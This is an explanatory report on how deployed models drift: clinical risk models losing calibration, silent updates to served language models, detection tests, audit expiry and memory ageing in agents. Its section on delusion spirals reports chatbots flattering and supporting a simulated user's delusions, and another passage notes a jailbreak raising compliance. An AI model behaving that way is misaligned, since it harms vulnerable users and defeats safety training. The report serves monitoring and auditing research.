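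Two models can fit the same training data equally well but make different predictions on new data. On one dataset, Vela and colleagues found that a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear regression stayed accurate. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a value higher than the highest one there. If a share price keeps climbing, the forest's predictions fall further behind, whereas a linear regression can extend the trend but may overshoot if the trend stops. Models can also rely on different inputs. When a laboratory changes its testing kit, a model that relies heavily on that test suddenly loses accuracy, while one that predicts equally well from age and medical history does not. Vela and colleagues also found that the settings chosen for training, and even the random numbers used to start it, could change how a model aged.

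### Heart operations in the United Kingdom

In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. They used the records of 227,087 adults who had operations in 42 hospitals between January 2012 and March 2019, of whom 6,258 died. They trained five types of model on the operations up to the end of 2016 and tested them, without retraining, on the 69,891 that followed. For comparison, they included EuroSCORE II, a formula that surgeons already use.

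They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They also measured calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual death rates, along with three other qualities. They then combined all five into a single index.

Every model declined on at least three of the five measures. Between the first quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2019, the index for gradient boosting fell by 0.029 to 0.716, the largest drop of the six models, but it was still the best. EuroSCORE II fell least but was the worst throughout. The fitted trends in AUC imply losses over the 27 months of about 0.01 for the random forest, nearly 0.02 for gradient boosting and nearly 0.04 for the neural network. Gradient boosting began ahead of the random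 forest and finished behind it, so anyone choosing between them by AUC at release would have picked the model that ranked patients less well two years later.

These changes are small and less certain than they look. The paper reports very small p-values for the drop between the two quarters, but they come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same patients, and resampling adds no new deaths. With roughly 70 deaths a month, chance alone typically moves a monthly AUC by about 0.03, which is more than the fitted decline of the two best models. All six models declining together adds little evidence, because they were all tested on the same patients. Some of the decline may also be seasonal. The sharpest dips, in late 2017 and the summer of 2018, coincided with changes in the proportion of urgent operations.

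Dong and colleagues extended their trend lines to 2030 and judged that the neural network would have lost a clinically significant amount of its usefulness by then, but that gradient boosting would not. This is a long extrapolation, since they measured the trends over little more than two years and extended them by nearly eleven.

### Medical models in service

Recent studies of deployed models suggest that their ranking of patients often degrades less than the probabilities and counts that hospitals act on. The largest study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million people to predict who will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Staff treat the top tenth as high-risk. Precision in that group fell from 18.3 per cent for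 predictions made at the end of 2016 to 14.3 per cent for those made at the end of 2020, with about 18,000 more false alarms. Overall accuracy and AUC barely changed. Nearly all of the drift came with the COVID-19 pandemic, and there was no significant drift from 2016 to 2018.

The paper's own figures suggest that most of the fall in precision came from a drop in the share of veterans who went into hospital or died, from 3.76 to 2.97 per cent. This was partly, no doubt, because people stayed away from hospitals. The score still flagged a tenth of veterans and caught about 48 per cent of those cases in both years, so it had hardly become worse at finding the people at risk. Even if a perfect score had flagged a tenth of the population, its precision would have fallen from about 38 to 30 per cent, which is the same proportional loss.

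The loss of accuracy still affected the health service's own statistics. One of its quality measures is the proportion of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which stayed between 2.6 and 2.9 per cent from 2018 to 2020. Although this measure barely changed, the proportion of false alarms among the high-risk veterans who received such care rose from 61 to 69 per cent over the same period.

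Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. One predicts which ward patients will need intensive care within a day. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.82 before release, 0.81 in the first six months of service and 0.78 afterwards. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. At a slope of 0.71, when the model predicts a tenfold difference in odds between two patients, the true difference is only about fivefold. A sepsis model followed almost the same course. A model based on scans was an exception, as its AUC fell further, from 0.86 to 0.79.

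In a 2026 study of emergency departments, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had an AUC of 0.860 in training and an average of 0.875 over the next six simulated years. Over the same period, the average error in the number of beds it predicted for each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly between 2020 and 2022. An inspector who checked only the AUC would have seen a slight improvement and missed the growing error in bed predictions.

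Some models lose accuracy very slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a 2026 study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, trained the same type of model separately on data from each year from 2008 to 2017, then tested every version on patients from 2018. The version trained on 2008 data scored an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the 2017 version and 0.881 for the best, which was trained on 2013 data. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so the older versions may still have been wrong about the level of risk.

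### What regulators ask of manufacturers

American rules on monitoring are still mostly advice. In January 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices, published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives. According to Cardiac Interventions Today (2025), the agency asked for comments on several topics, including the use of a performance monitoring plan to reduce risk. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing this guidance is one of the agency's main goals for the 2027 fiscal year, so it was still a draft in October 2026.

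The FDA has finished its guidance on change plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device in advance. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission as long as the device remains safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the August 2025 guidance on what to put in such a plan is not binding.

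The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that manufacturers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asks manufacturers what prompts a closer look at a device, and how they define and respond to a decline in its performance. These questions suggest that the FDA had no settled standard for unacceptable decline.

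European law will be stricter, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will only apply to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to a summary by the European Parliament. These duties include monitoring after sale, and the law firm Taylor Wessing stresses that they add to the existing law on devices. Products already on the market also get a grace period. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if one unit was lawfully sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are covered too. The oldest models may therefore be among the last to come under the new duties.

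### Outcomes that arrive late, or never

Measuring a model's accuracy in service requires knowing the actual outcomes, which can take time. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the delay was shortest for transfers to intensive care, at one to three days, and longest for confirmed diagnoses, at two to eight weeks. The veterans' score predicts events over 90 days, so no one can fully check a prediction until that period ends. A model that predicts five-year survival could be obsolete before its first results are complete.

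Operators never learn whether some predictions were correct, often because they acted on them. When a bank blocks a payment that its model scores as fraudulent, nobody finds out whether the payment was genuine unless the customer complains. The bank does learn about the payments it lets through, so it can count the frauds it missed but not all of its false alarms. It could estimate the false alarms by letting through a small random sample of suspicious payments, though some of these would be fraudulent. Hospitals can rarely do the equivalent with patients.

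Without outcomes for new cases, analysts can estimate accuracy in two main ways. One is to reweight old cases with known outcomes to match the new mix of inputs. Suppose a hard winter raises the number of abnormal blood tests in the hospital example from 200 to 300 in every 1,000, while the original risks of 50 and 5 per cent still hold. The analyst can then predict that 150 flagged patients and 35 of the rest will return, so the model should catch 81 per cent of those who return. The other way is to average the model's own probabilities. If it gives each flagged patient a 50 per cent risk, about half of them should return.

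Both methods assume that P(y|x) has not changed. After the new drug and the earlier discharges, both would still estimate the precision at 50 per cent, when it was actually 20 per cent. Guan and colleagues list other signals that need no outcomes, such as the model's confidence and how often it makes each prediction, but these would not have changed either. Such estimates are useful when there is independent reason to think that only the inputs have changed, but they cannot show whether this is true.

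Faults in the supply of data are easier to spot because a hospital can count missing inputs the same day, without waiting for outcomes. In Kopanitsa's study, calibration got worse as more inputs were missing or late when the model ran, for example because a laboratory result was still pending. Together with changes in which inputs were available, missing and late inputs explained an additional 21 to 28 percentage points of the variation in calibration, compared with 5 to 7 for changes in the patient population. A study of four systems in one organisation cannot establish that missing data caused the decline.

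A harder problem is that people act on predictions. Suppose again that 100 of the 200 flagged patients would come back as emergencies if nobody intervened. Nurses telephone all 200 and prevent 60 of the returns, so only 40 patients come back. The hospital's records now show a precision of 20 per cent, the same as when the model had aged. This time, however, the model is no less accurate than before, and the programme is succeeding. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will learn to associate an abnormal blood test with low risk. It may then stop flagging the patients whom the calls were protecting.

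The effect can also hide real ageing. Suppose the model later deteriorates until only 40 of its 200 flagged patients are at risk, and the nurses, tired of false alarms, have stopped telephoning. Those 40 patients come back, so the recorded precision is still 20 per cent. Kopanitsa cites earlier research on this kind of feedback, in which alert fatigue and excessive trust in alerts change both the data a model receives and the outcomes that follow. To separate the model's accuracy from the effect of the calls, the hospital has to record who received one. Ideally, it would also choose at random who gets a call, but this is acceptable only when going without one does little harm.

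### When lost accuracy is dangerous

A decline in accuracy becomes a safety problem when it leads to a harmful decision that nobody corrects in time. Most of the datasets behind the 91 per cent figure could not directly lead to such a decision. A worse forecast of flight delays, for example, wastes people's time. An error of seven beds a day may mean overtime in one hospital and patients waiting in corridors in another that is already full. If a sepsis model misses a patient, the danger depends on whether a nurse would notice anyway, which is less likely if the ward has cut back its own checks because staff trust the model.

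The harm from a decline in calibration depends as much on how staff use the predictions as on the size of the decline. Staff who use the veterans' score act on the tenth of people with the highest scores, so they would pick the same people even if every predicted risk were double what it should be. A ward that responds whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed threshold would get many more alarms from the same error. If the predictions were too low, it would miss patients whom the model still ranked correctly.

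The 18,000 extra false alarms among veterans mainly risked wasting staff time and attention. A fall in the proportion of at-risk veterans whom the score identified would be more worrying. Kolla and colleagues estimated that this proportion fell from 50.2 per cent in 2019 to 48.0 per cent in 2020, or by about 3,500 people, but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no change.

A small average loss of accuracy can hide a large loss in one group. If a model's overall share of missed cases rises from 10 to 11 per cent, and all the additional misses fall in a group that makes up 2 per cent of cases, the model now misses 60 per cent of that group's cases. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore advises laboratories to track clinically important errors and results for subgroups, and to set in advance one threshold for a warning and another for stopping. Dong and colleagues point out that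 heart surgeons have not yet agreed where to set such thresholds.

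## Does a language model stay the same under the same name?

A shop that rents a language model may not know when the weights change, whereas a hospital that runs its own predictive model does, because somebody has to install the new ones. Researchers call a change to a served system a "silent update" if it affects behaviour and the developer does not disclose it.

### What a name covers

An alias such as gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever version the developer currently prefers, whereas a pinned name, which often includes a date, should always refer to the same version. *Silent Updates*, which examined nine developers and seven companies that host other firms' models, traced the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An owner who wants stable weights should therefore use a pinned name, although much else in the system can still change.

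A host may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which slightly alters every calculation. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed the precision it used for each model. Routing software decides which server, and sometimes which model, handles a request. Sampling code picks each token, or fragment of text. System instructions, which the developer places ahead of every conversation, can change overnight. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered instructions reached users of the chatbot Grok three times in 2025, and that two cases were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Developers also set the default reasoning effort, which is how long a model works on a problem before answering, and run safety filters that block some requests and replies.

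Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, compared what six providers promise about keeping a model the same under the same name. Four offered pinned names, but only Anthropic promised without restriction that the model version behind a pinned name would stay fixed. That promise does not cover Anthropic's infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. On 1 July 2026, for example, Anthropic returned its model Fable 5 to service with unchanged weights but a new safety filter. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

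### GPT-4 in 2023 and ChatGPT-5 in 2025

Public concern about models changing under the same name goes back to the summer of 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. Programmers could choose a version by date, while ChatGPT users got whichever one OpenAI was serving. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 per cent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

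Much of the apparent decline came from a change of format. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the automatic judge from running it. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70 per cent of the June programs passed, compared with 52 per cent of the March ones, so the code itself had improved.

The result on prime numbers is harder to interpret. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the first draft, pointed out that every number in the original test was prime. When it tested 500 composite numbers without small factors, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The critique argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the results did not show a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues' later draft includes 500 composite numbers, and the fall from 84 to 51 per cent comes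 from that balanced test. However, they drew the composites at random, and most composite numbers have an obvious factor. A rule that calls every number prime unless it is divisible by 2, 3 or 5 would score about 91 per cent on such a test, so the March version's 84 per cent does not show that it could test for primes.

A change of format can still do damage, since software that directly runs the code GPT-4 writes would have stopped working in June. The update seems to have improved safety. In March, GPT-4 answered 21 of 100 questions that it should have refused, and in June it answered five. When Chen and colleagues added a popular jailbreak, a wording designed to defeat a model's safety training, the number fell from 78 to 31. GPT-3.5 went from two to eight without the jailbreak, a rise small enough to be chance. With the jailbreak, it answered nearly every question in both months.

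Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared results from mid-August and early October 2025 for the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest. Another model played a user sliding into mania or conspiracy theories, in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 then graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. The August replies showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. The October replies showed more helpful behaviour than harmful, by a ratio of a similar order. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found a smaller ratio, about 2.6 to one in favour of helpful behaviour.

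ChatGPT-4o barely changed between the same two dates, which makes a fault in the test a less likely explanation. The name of the model that did change is an alias that OpenAI points at whatever version ChatGPT is using, so some change was to be expected, but its size was surprising. The change was an improvement, unlike the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI soon rolled back. Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, as in ChatGPT, so a safety test of one is weak evidence about the other.

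There is less evidence of large changes behind pinned names. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge and measured its influence on the preferences of agents that adapt to its verdicts. The average influence was 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and the name were the same, and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. But a fault in their software could also produce an exact zero every time, so this one case is not strong evidence.

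### Six changes at Anthropic

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic's own investigations. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers three infrastructure faults in August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its programming agent, Claude Code, and related products in March and April 2026. None of these faults or changes altered a model's weights.

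| Change | Began | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Fix began on 4 September and reached all of Anthropic's own services by 16 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
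| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The routing fault of August 2025 at first sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, and those servers gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic raised the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than four in a million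 requests for the same model.

The second fault was a bad setting on one type of chip. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third problem began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic's models calculate the probabilities of the next token in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chips, had converted some of the steps to 32 bits. The two sets of results could disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers found the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.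 The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending partly on how many requests the chip was processing together, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Average scores also hide a fault that affects only some requests. If the misrouted requests had scored ten points lower on some test, the overall score would have dropped by only 0.08 points in early August, and by 1.6 points in the worst hour.

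The changes of 2026 began as deliberate attempts to make the product faster or less wordy. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence, and it explained the change in a message in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after a month Anthropic reversed the change.

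The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made the program clear it again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug went unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and trials by Anthropic's own staff. It arose only in sessions that users had left and resumed, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, so finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later asked its models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

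The third was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no loss. During the investigation, Anthropic removed instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after release.

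Complaints prompted both investigations. In 2026 the API was unaffected, so a customer who monitored the same models there would have found nothing wrong.

### From lost quality to lost safety

Anthropic describes both episodes as losses of quality and reports no dangerous replies, so the episodes are not evidence that its models became less safe. Its usual checks before a release include safety evaluations, but the published accounts do not show whether the faults had no effect on safety or had one that the evaluations could not detect.

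The episodes show that serious faults can reach users through ordinary engineering work, and some of the same mechanisms could affect safety. When a model is about to refuse a request, the most probable first token is usually the start of the refusal. A sampling fault that drops this token could make the model begin a different reply. As with predictive models, the danger also depends on how the model is used. An agent that loses its record of why it changed a piece of code is more dangerous when working on a hospital's dosing software than on a hobby website.

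Complaints are also likely to reveal a loss of quality sooner than a loss of safety. A programmer whose code stops working has good reason to report it, unlike someone who gets instructions that the model should have refused to give. A user whose delusions the model encourages may even be pleased with it. Anthropic took several weeks to trace faults that annoyed many of its most attentive customers, and a model that had become worse at refusing might go unnoticed for longer.

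### How outsiders detect a change

The obvious test is to ask the same questions again and compare the answers. Because replies are partly random, the tester first has to know how often an unchanged version gives different answers. Chen and colleagues ran an opinion survey twice on each of two versions of GPT-3.5, and 2.8 per cent of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. Between the two versions, 27 per cent differed, far more than chance would produce. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that neither Chen and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues reported how small a change they could have detected.

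Repeated questioning is also expensive. One project tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because the testing cost $5 a day. A more general method collects many replies to the same prompts at two dates and tests whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution. This method requires a lot of text, though the tester doesn't have to know the correct answers.

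Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method, which uses the probabilities behind the reply. Some services will return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this several times at each date. Let a_i be the average log-probability of token i at the first date, b_i the average at the second, and n the number of different tokens that appear. The test statistic is the average absolute difference:

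S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|.

Suppose only two tokens appear, and their averages are −0.50 and −1.20 in ten early replies, then −0.62 and −1.00 in ten later ones. Then S = (0.12 + 0.20)/2 = 0.16. The averages also fluctuate when the model hasn't changed, because a server's rounding errors depend on what else it is processing. To allow for this, the researchers pool the 20 replies, split them at random into two groups of ten, calculate S again, and repeat this many times. If random splits rarely give a value as high as 0.16, the model has probably changed.

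Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which the weights are adjusted once in response to one conversation. It had a 0.92 probability of scoring a changed copy higher than an unchanged one, compared with 0.88 for a set of algebra questions and 0.67 for the comparison of whole replies. The uncertainty ranges for the method and the algebra questions overlap, so its clearest advantage is cost. Hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for whole replies. All three methods had trouble detecting a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

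The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They counted only large changes, where S exceeded 1.0, which means that the probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. All but three of the 37 involved models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. Nobody has confirmed the changes. Two of the companies that the researchers asked said they could not share details, although one added that it makes changes regularly.

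Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach return log-probabilities, and a provider can obstruct the method. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that needs only the replies. It uses prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. If their scores differ by δ, the odds between them are e^(δ/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.01 gives odds of 1.01 to one, which would take tens of thousands of replies to distinguish from a tie. At a temperature of 0.001, the same gap gives odds of 22,000 to one. At low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can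 therefore turn an even split into the same answer almost every time.

Prompts that produce more than one answer at the lowest temperature are easy to find for most models. The tester sends short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. With five of these prompts and three replies to each, hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and a changed copy scored higher than an unchanged one 90 per cent of the time. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method detected lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

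None of these tests can show whether a change is harmful. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial alteration to the table that converts the model's output into text. A single step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation would trigger an alarm, though users might not notice any difference. Conversely, a new safety filter that acts only on questions about weapons would not change the reply to "x". A fault that affects a small part of the traffic is also easy to miss. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests, an hourly test would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and the unusual result would have looked like noise. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the safety tests, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the earlier results still hold.

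### When an audit expires

Regulators and customers often rely on tests done months earlier. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini examined whether such evidence lasts that long by asking language models to act as investors. Each model read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, while Facchini varied the founder's name and university. Of the four models Facchini audited in September 2025, a year later two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service.

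The fourth, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still in service under its pinned name, and Facchini sent it the same 5,400 prompts again. It had offered founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than others in 2025, and €12,966 more in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names, about 0.3 standard deviations in 2025, had disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect had changed significantly in the strictest test, which accounts for there being only 36 founder names and nine comparisons. A third run five weeks later gave almost the same premium for elite universities as the second, which suggests that the change over the year was more than ordinary variation.

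The cause is uncertain, because Facchini did not record in 2025 which version the server reported. The audit's main conclusion still held, since every model in the study favoured elite founders at every date. But its measurement of the size of the bias became outdated, which matters if a regulator sets a numerical limit.

Owners can't count on a warning before a model changes. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and that no contract guarantees a stable model. In both cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, a provider that had promised six months gave three. When a provider redirects a name to another model, the replies may not show the change. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, a change it announced in its changelog.

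According to *Silent Updates*, seven of the nine developers publish numerical results of safety evaluations, but only Anthropic names the exact version it tested, and only in part. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the system they are using is the one that was evaluated. For instance, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 refers to gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and no public information links these names. Six of the nine also have terms of use that restrict or may discourage independent benchmarking. One reviewer did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable. The technical obstacle to verification is small, however, because the host Replicate already labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, which changes if the contents do.

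Facchini proposes that changes to the model, rather than the calendar, should trigger a new audit, and that every reply should identify the version that produced it. *Silent Updates* proposes full re-evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals shift beyond a set threshold, and new documentation when its answers to a fixed set of prompts drift. It also proposes a public log of changes to components such as instructions, filters, routing and reasoning effort. Such a log would have helped in August 2025, when Anthropic itself did not at first connect a jump in complaints with the change to its traffic on the same day. The log would have been less useful for the sampling fault, since sampling code is not on the proposed list and the engineers thought they were fixing a problem.

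Re-evaluation also costs far more than detection. Monitoring its assistant's model for changes costs the shop a few dollars a year at most. If an alarm sounds, the shop needs about 30,000 new conversations without a wrongful refund to show again, using the zero-failure bound, that such refunds occur in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations.

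## Do agents with memory accumulate faults?

An agent with memory can change even when its weights and serving software stay the same, because it writes part of its own future input. Suppose the kitchen shop lets its assistant keep notes. After each conversation, the assistant either saves the full text or has the model extract what seems useful, such as "Mrs Bell's oven has a five-year warranty". It stores the result in a file or database. When Mrs Bell returns, the system searches for the notes most similar to her question and copies the top few into the prompt. Some systems skip the search and copy in the whole memory. The model then reads the notes with her question and writes a reply.

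Let M_t be the memory at the start of session t, and H_t the conversation in that session. The memory for the next session is

M_(t+1) = U(M_t, H_t),

where U is the procedure for writing notes. The reply y to a question x is a random draw from the distribution

π_θ(y | x, R(x, M_t)),

where R selects the notes and θ stands for the weights. Although θ never changes, the reply also depends on M_t. Two shops that install the same version on the same day will have different assistants a month later. A safety test of a new copy, whose memory is empty, therefore examines an assistant that returning customers never meet.

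### Lost, confused and outdated facts

Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents remember facts over many sessions. Its six scenarios include acting as a personal assistant, keeping a record of project decisions and planning software changes. The researchers tested ten memory systems with six OpenAI and Anthropic models, mostly small and cheap, in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions.

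The main runs last 50 sessions. In the first eight, a simulated user mentions a dozen personal facts, such as a library membership number. Later sessions introduce similar facts about other people, such as an uncle's membership number. The agent answers the same questions about the user at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. These runs contain as much competing material as the 200-session runs, so the number of sessions is a poor guide to how fast an agent would age in ordinary use.

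Fixed rules, rather than another model, score the answers. An answer counts as correct if it gives the expected name or number with at most two extra words. A stronger model that could read the whole history got 99 per cent right, so nearly all the questions could be answered from that history.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of ageing and measure each separately:

- Compression occurs when a memory drops details as the agent writes and rewrites it. The measure is the share of facts missing from the memory at session 50.
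- Interference occurs when a fact is still in the memory but similar facts crowd it out. The measure is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that the memory still holds.
- Revision failures occur when a fact has changed and the agent gives a superseded value. The measure is the share of changed facts for which it does so at session 50.
- Maintenance failures occur when an operator's change makes the memory lose facts. At session 30, the researchers replaced the model that writes the memory, then counted how many more facts were missing at the end than in an identical run without the replacement. A provider that redirects a model's name to another model could cause the same kind of loss.

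The results below, in per cent, are for six of the memory systems with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Lower is better throughout.

| Memory system | How it works | Facts lost | Fall in accuracy on stored facts | Outdated answers | Extra facts lost after model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Keeps every message and searches them | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | Files conversations under topics and searches them | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
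| SimpleMem | Extracts short notes and searches them | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Self-managed | Edits a notebook after each session | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summarize | Rewrites one summary after each session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session and summarises the rest | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

No system did best on every measure. Systems that kept everything lost no facts but often returned an old value. Consolidating rarely returned an old value, but by session 50 it had lost nearly all the facts that never changed, so there were almost none left to lose when the model was replaced. Part of that loss arose because the researchers limited each summary to about 2 per cent of the words it replaced. The figures for model changes are also uncertain. For Summarize, the average of 24 per cent is only about two standard errors from zero.

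A better model helps only with the steps that the model performs itself. The notebook lost 76 per cent of the facts when gpt-4o-mini kept it, 9 per cent with gpt-6-luna and 1 per cent with Anthropic's claude-haiku-5.5. In Naive RAG, a search selects what the model sees, and accuracy at session 50 differed less between the same three models, at 58, 62 and 69 per cent. Some questions stay hard even without a search. When gpt-6-luna could read the whole history, it correctly counted the values a fact had had in 92 per cent of cases when there were six, but in only 6 per cent when there were 30. It could still give the current value 83 per cent of the time.

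### Finding the stage that failed

A wrong answer does not show which part of the memory needs repair. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeat each question with some stages replaced by ideal ones. Let A₁ be the accuracy of the agent as it stands. A₂ is its accuracy when an ideal search returns every relevant item from its own memory, and A₃ its accuracy when it receives the relevant passages of the original conversations. Both ideal versions also supply the competing facts, without marking which is right. The total error then splits into three parts:

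1 − A₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + (1 − A₃).

The first part of the error comes from retrieval, the second from writing, and the third from the model's use of the evidence. If the three accuracies were 60, 85 and 98 per cent, retrieval would account for 25 points of error, writing for 13 and use for 2. The researchers present the split as a rough guide to where to look, because the stages can interact.

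One question in this experiment was which bank the user's budgeting app works with. The correct answer was ZephyrBank, but six of the seven memory systems answered StarlingBank, which works with another person's app. An ideal search corrected three of them. The other three needed the original conversation because their memories had lost the link between the user's app and its bank.

Routine trimming of an agent's memory can also delete facts. In one run, the user mentioned a favourite cosmetics brand in session 4. The agent's summary kept growing, and by session 30 the line about the brand had moved from 40 to 93 per cent of the way through the text. The software then cut the summary to its word limit, which removed the brand. In another run, gpt-4o-mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update and left five. When asked about the brand in later sessions, it eventually named the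 brands of the user's colleague and former room-mate instead.

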